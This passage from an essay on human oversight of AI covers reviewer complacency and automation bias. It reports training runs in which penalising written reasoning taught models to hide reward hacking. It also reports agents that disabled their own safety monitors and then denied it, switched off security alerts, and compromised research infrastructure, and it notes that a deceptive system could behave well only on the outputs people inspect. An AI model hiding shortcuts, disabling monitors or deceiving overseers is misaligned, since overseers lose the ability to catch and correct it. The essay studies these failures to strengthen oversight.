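The second lesson may be less alarming than it sounds, because fewer errors can get through even when reviewers become less careful. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of 1,000 outputs wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 20 get through. Its successor gets only 1% wrong, but the reviewers, who now seldom find anything, catch just 30% of the errors, so seven get through. The people who use the outputs are better off unless each missed error does about three times as much harm as before (20 ÷ 7 ≈ 2.9). Even if the reviewers stopped checking altogether, ten errors would get through, half as many as with the first system.

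Missed errors could well become more harmful, because people give more important work to a system they trust. A better model may also stop making the obvious mistakes first, leaving the ones that are harder to notice. More output would add to the harm. If people asked the successor model for three times as many outputs, 21 errors would get through instead of 7.

The catch rates are invented, but psychologists have measured something similar in visual search. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up sooner on an image after seeing many without a tool. Still, these rates imply 35 missed tools per 1,000 images when tools were most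 common and only three when they were rarest.

The tendency to miss rare targets also depends on the task. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that most of this effect disappeared when people could take back a hasty answer. *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, 2009) replied that harder searches still produced many misses. Code reviewers can usually change their minds before a merge, but finding a subtle bug is more like a hard search.

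Reviewing AI output is also difficult because reviewers see the machine's answer before they have formed their own. People tend to go along with such answers even when other information contradicts them, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students do a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one.

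Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the scans correctly when the supplied rating was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

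People may check a machine least when its reliability stays about the same. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, found that people caught 82% of an automated system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant. This fits the suggestion that code reviewers become more sceptical when a model answers the same request differently each time.

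The fall in scrutiny probably does carry over, even though Yu and colleagues could not tell whether habituation or better code caused it. It is much less clear that oversight as a whole gets worse. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is good news, but anyone checking for cheating is now looking for something rarer.

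Planting known faults in AI output would help reviewers spot rare faults, as well as measure what they catch. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, made people more likely to spot rare ones afterwards.

### When a penalty teaches concealment

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search it for signs of misbehavior. An agent might write that it can't fix a program and will make the tests pass some other way. Developers call this shortcut reward hacking, because the model earns a good score without doing the task.

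In October 2026, Google reported on a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning (quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

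If the 26% rise means 26% more shortcuts, which is a rough assumption, there were about 459 silent shortcuts at the end for every 112 at the start. Someone who only counted the words would have thought the penalty was working. In a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

*CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found much the same thing. GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, and detected reward hacking far better than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. Adding such a monitor to the training objective helped at first, but with heavier training the model learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat. The first result is encouraging for oversight because a weaker model could monitor a stronger one, but this worked only as long as the stronger model's reasoning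 revealed its intentions.

Judges face a similar problem when a lawyer admits to filing invented cases. Some judges have said that candour would probably have earned a lighter penalty, but one removed three lawyers from a case after they admitted using ChatGPT. In both settings, whoever imposes the penalty learns about some faults only because the offender reveals them, and penalising admissions can discourage people from making them.

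The causes are different, though. A lawyer can read about someone else's punishment, estimate her own chance of being caught and decide to keep quiet. Training can have the same effect without any decision by the model. If a shortcut scores worse with a comment disclosing it than without one, the model becomes more likely to leave the comment out, whether or not it has anything like a wish to deceive. A model's written reasoning is also more like a lawyer's private notes than a confession to a judge, so developers who penalise it lose a kind of evidence that courts rarely see.

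The evidence for this lesson is also better for models than for lawyers, because Google could compare training runs with and without the penalty, whereas no court can put the same lawyer through the same case under two sets of rules. A developer can still penalise shortcuts that show up in the finished work without penalising the model's reasoning. This means tolerating some faults that the model has openly described, much as a safe harbour lets a lawyer withdraw a bad brief without a fine.

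### Evidence that other people can check

Checks that produce evidence may last longer than appeals to be careful because they depend less on goodwill. A script that reproduces a bug works the same way whoever sends it, whereas a maintainer who asks people to check their work has to persuade each new contributor, and coding agents seldom open the file that contains the request. There is little direct proof that these checks last longer, since most of the policies are less than a year old.

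Checking evidence can take much less ability than producing it, which is its main attraction for overseeing more capable AI. Formal proof is the clearest case, but the same is true outside mathematics. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for opposing answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed for the judge that each quotation was genuine. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate.

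The judges in that experiment lacked information rather than ability. They could have answered the questions themselves if they had read the story. It is less certain that a debate would help someone who had all the relevant facts but could not follow the arguments.

The reliability of evidence also depends on the test that produced it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, were broken. The company found the faults using AI agents supervised by humans and a separate group of human annotators. Broken tasks can mislead people about what a model can do, and OpenAI uses results from such tests to inform its decisions about safety and release. A model trained on faulty tasks may also learn to exploit the faults.

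Some important questions have no test yet. A programmer can rerun a script to see whether a bug is real, but there is no similar check for whether a research idea deserves a year's work, or for how a system would behave with powers nobody has given it. The lesson carries over well to questions that people can state precisely. For the others, reviewers still have to rely on judgment, which takes time and attention.

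### How AI laboratories check their own systems

Researchers at AI companies are a professional community too, and they use more capable systems than most people do. In September, OpenAI described agents carrying out well-defined research tasks while people set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise finds that parts of AI research are becoming automated but "humans remain involved".

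People are intervening less often when agents work on long tasks. In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention over the previous six months. Its second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, found that by October agents were completing 35% of tasks in that range unaided, up from 13% in March. For tasks of two to four hours, the share rose from 23% to 46%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the figures don't show how much the agents themselves improved.

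Agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Monitoring is a form of checking, so OpenAI's researchers have already handed some checking to machines. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company still describes humans as "central to AI development".

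These figures measure how often agents finish a task, not how closely anyone reads the result. A researcher might leave an agent alone for six hours and then examine every line, or steer it constantly and never look at the final code. The September report used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and included only tasks whose true outcome the classifier could determine. Planted faults would be a better measure of review depth here too.

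Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct for AI models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Each team decides how to review the coding agents that Agarwal and colleagues discuss, whereas Microsoft wants to build some of the restraint into the model. That would address a weakness that Yang and colleagues found when their agents kept contributing to projects that banned them. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published in September, and it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

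OpenAI also wants laboratories to develop a "norm of public disclosure" about how much AI is speeding up their research. It wants governments to require such reports, and it plans to keep publishing its own whether or not they do. In Bicchieri's terms, that plan is closer to a private habit than to a norm. Publishing would become a norm if laboratories did it partly because they expected their rivals to publish and to object to any laboratory that didn't.

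In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments, after early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, researchers allocated 59.2% less computing power to Astra-class models in the affected kind of training, but their use of other models rose enough to offset about 85% of that drop. OpenAI may have intended this, since the other models presumably carried less risk, but a rule that covers one model does little to slow research as a whole. People who write checking rules elsewhere could expect a similar shift towards whatever work the rules leave out.

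### Where the comparison breaks down

In nearly all the professional cases, somebody could have recognised the error by looking in the right place. Avianca's lawyers searched for the cases, and Rudge knew his colleague had not written the book. When a system outperforms every available reviewer, a reviewer might study the faulty step for an unlimited time and still think it was right. Remedies for inattention would not help. Planted faults wouldn't reveal the problem either, because people can plant only the kinds of fault they already understand. A team could have an excellent record on planted faults and still miss every error of a kind it had never imagined.

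Researchers can study part of this problem now by having people who know less than the system do the reviewing and having experts score the results, as Khan and colleagues did by hiding the story from their judges. This approach works only while some experts still know the answers.

Another difference is that a system might mislead its overseers on purpose. The professions have some experience of such deception, including invented debugger sessions at curl and lawyers who lied about using AI. People exposed those lies by consulting something the liar couldn't alter, such as a legal database or the program's code. But an AI agent may have access to the tools people use to check it. On 6 October, an OpenAI agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the human programmer that it hadn't, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI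 agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Three days earlier, another agent had switched off security alerts after being told not to send messages on the workplace chat app.

OpenAI has not determined whether these agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring. A month earlier, it had disclosed six other cases of models acting deceptively (Slashdot, *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively*, 2026). It said then that it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

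Deliberate deception would also undermine random sampling, which otherwise works well for rare errors. When mistakes are accidental, the error rate in a random 5% of the work is a fair estimate of the rate in the rest. But a deceptive system that can tell which outputs people will inspect can behave well on those, which makes a clean sample very weak evidence about the rest. People would have to keep the choice of sample secret until the work was finished and prevent the agents from changing the monitors.

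The professions have also had time to learn from their mistakes. After *Mata*, for example, lawyers and judges could draw lessons before the next case. Learning this way is slow, and it works only if the damage is small enough for everyone to carry on.

OpenAI responded much faster in July, when it found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training, paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This fits the earlier pattern that rules change quickly when the people who suffer from a failure also control the rules. The pattern is less reassuring about failures that mainly harm outsiders, or that are so severe that nobody could revise the rules afterwards.

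Industries where accidents can be disastrous try to learn from near misses. In the United States, pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty if they do so within ten days. A laboratory could likewise treat a disabled monitor as a failure worth investigating, even when nothing else went wrong. But near misses can reassure people, as the shuttle's safe returns reassured the engineers in Vaughan's account.
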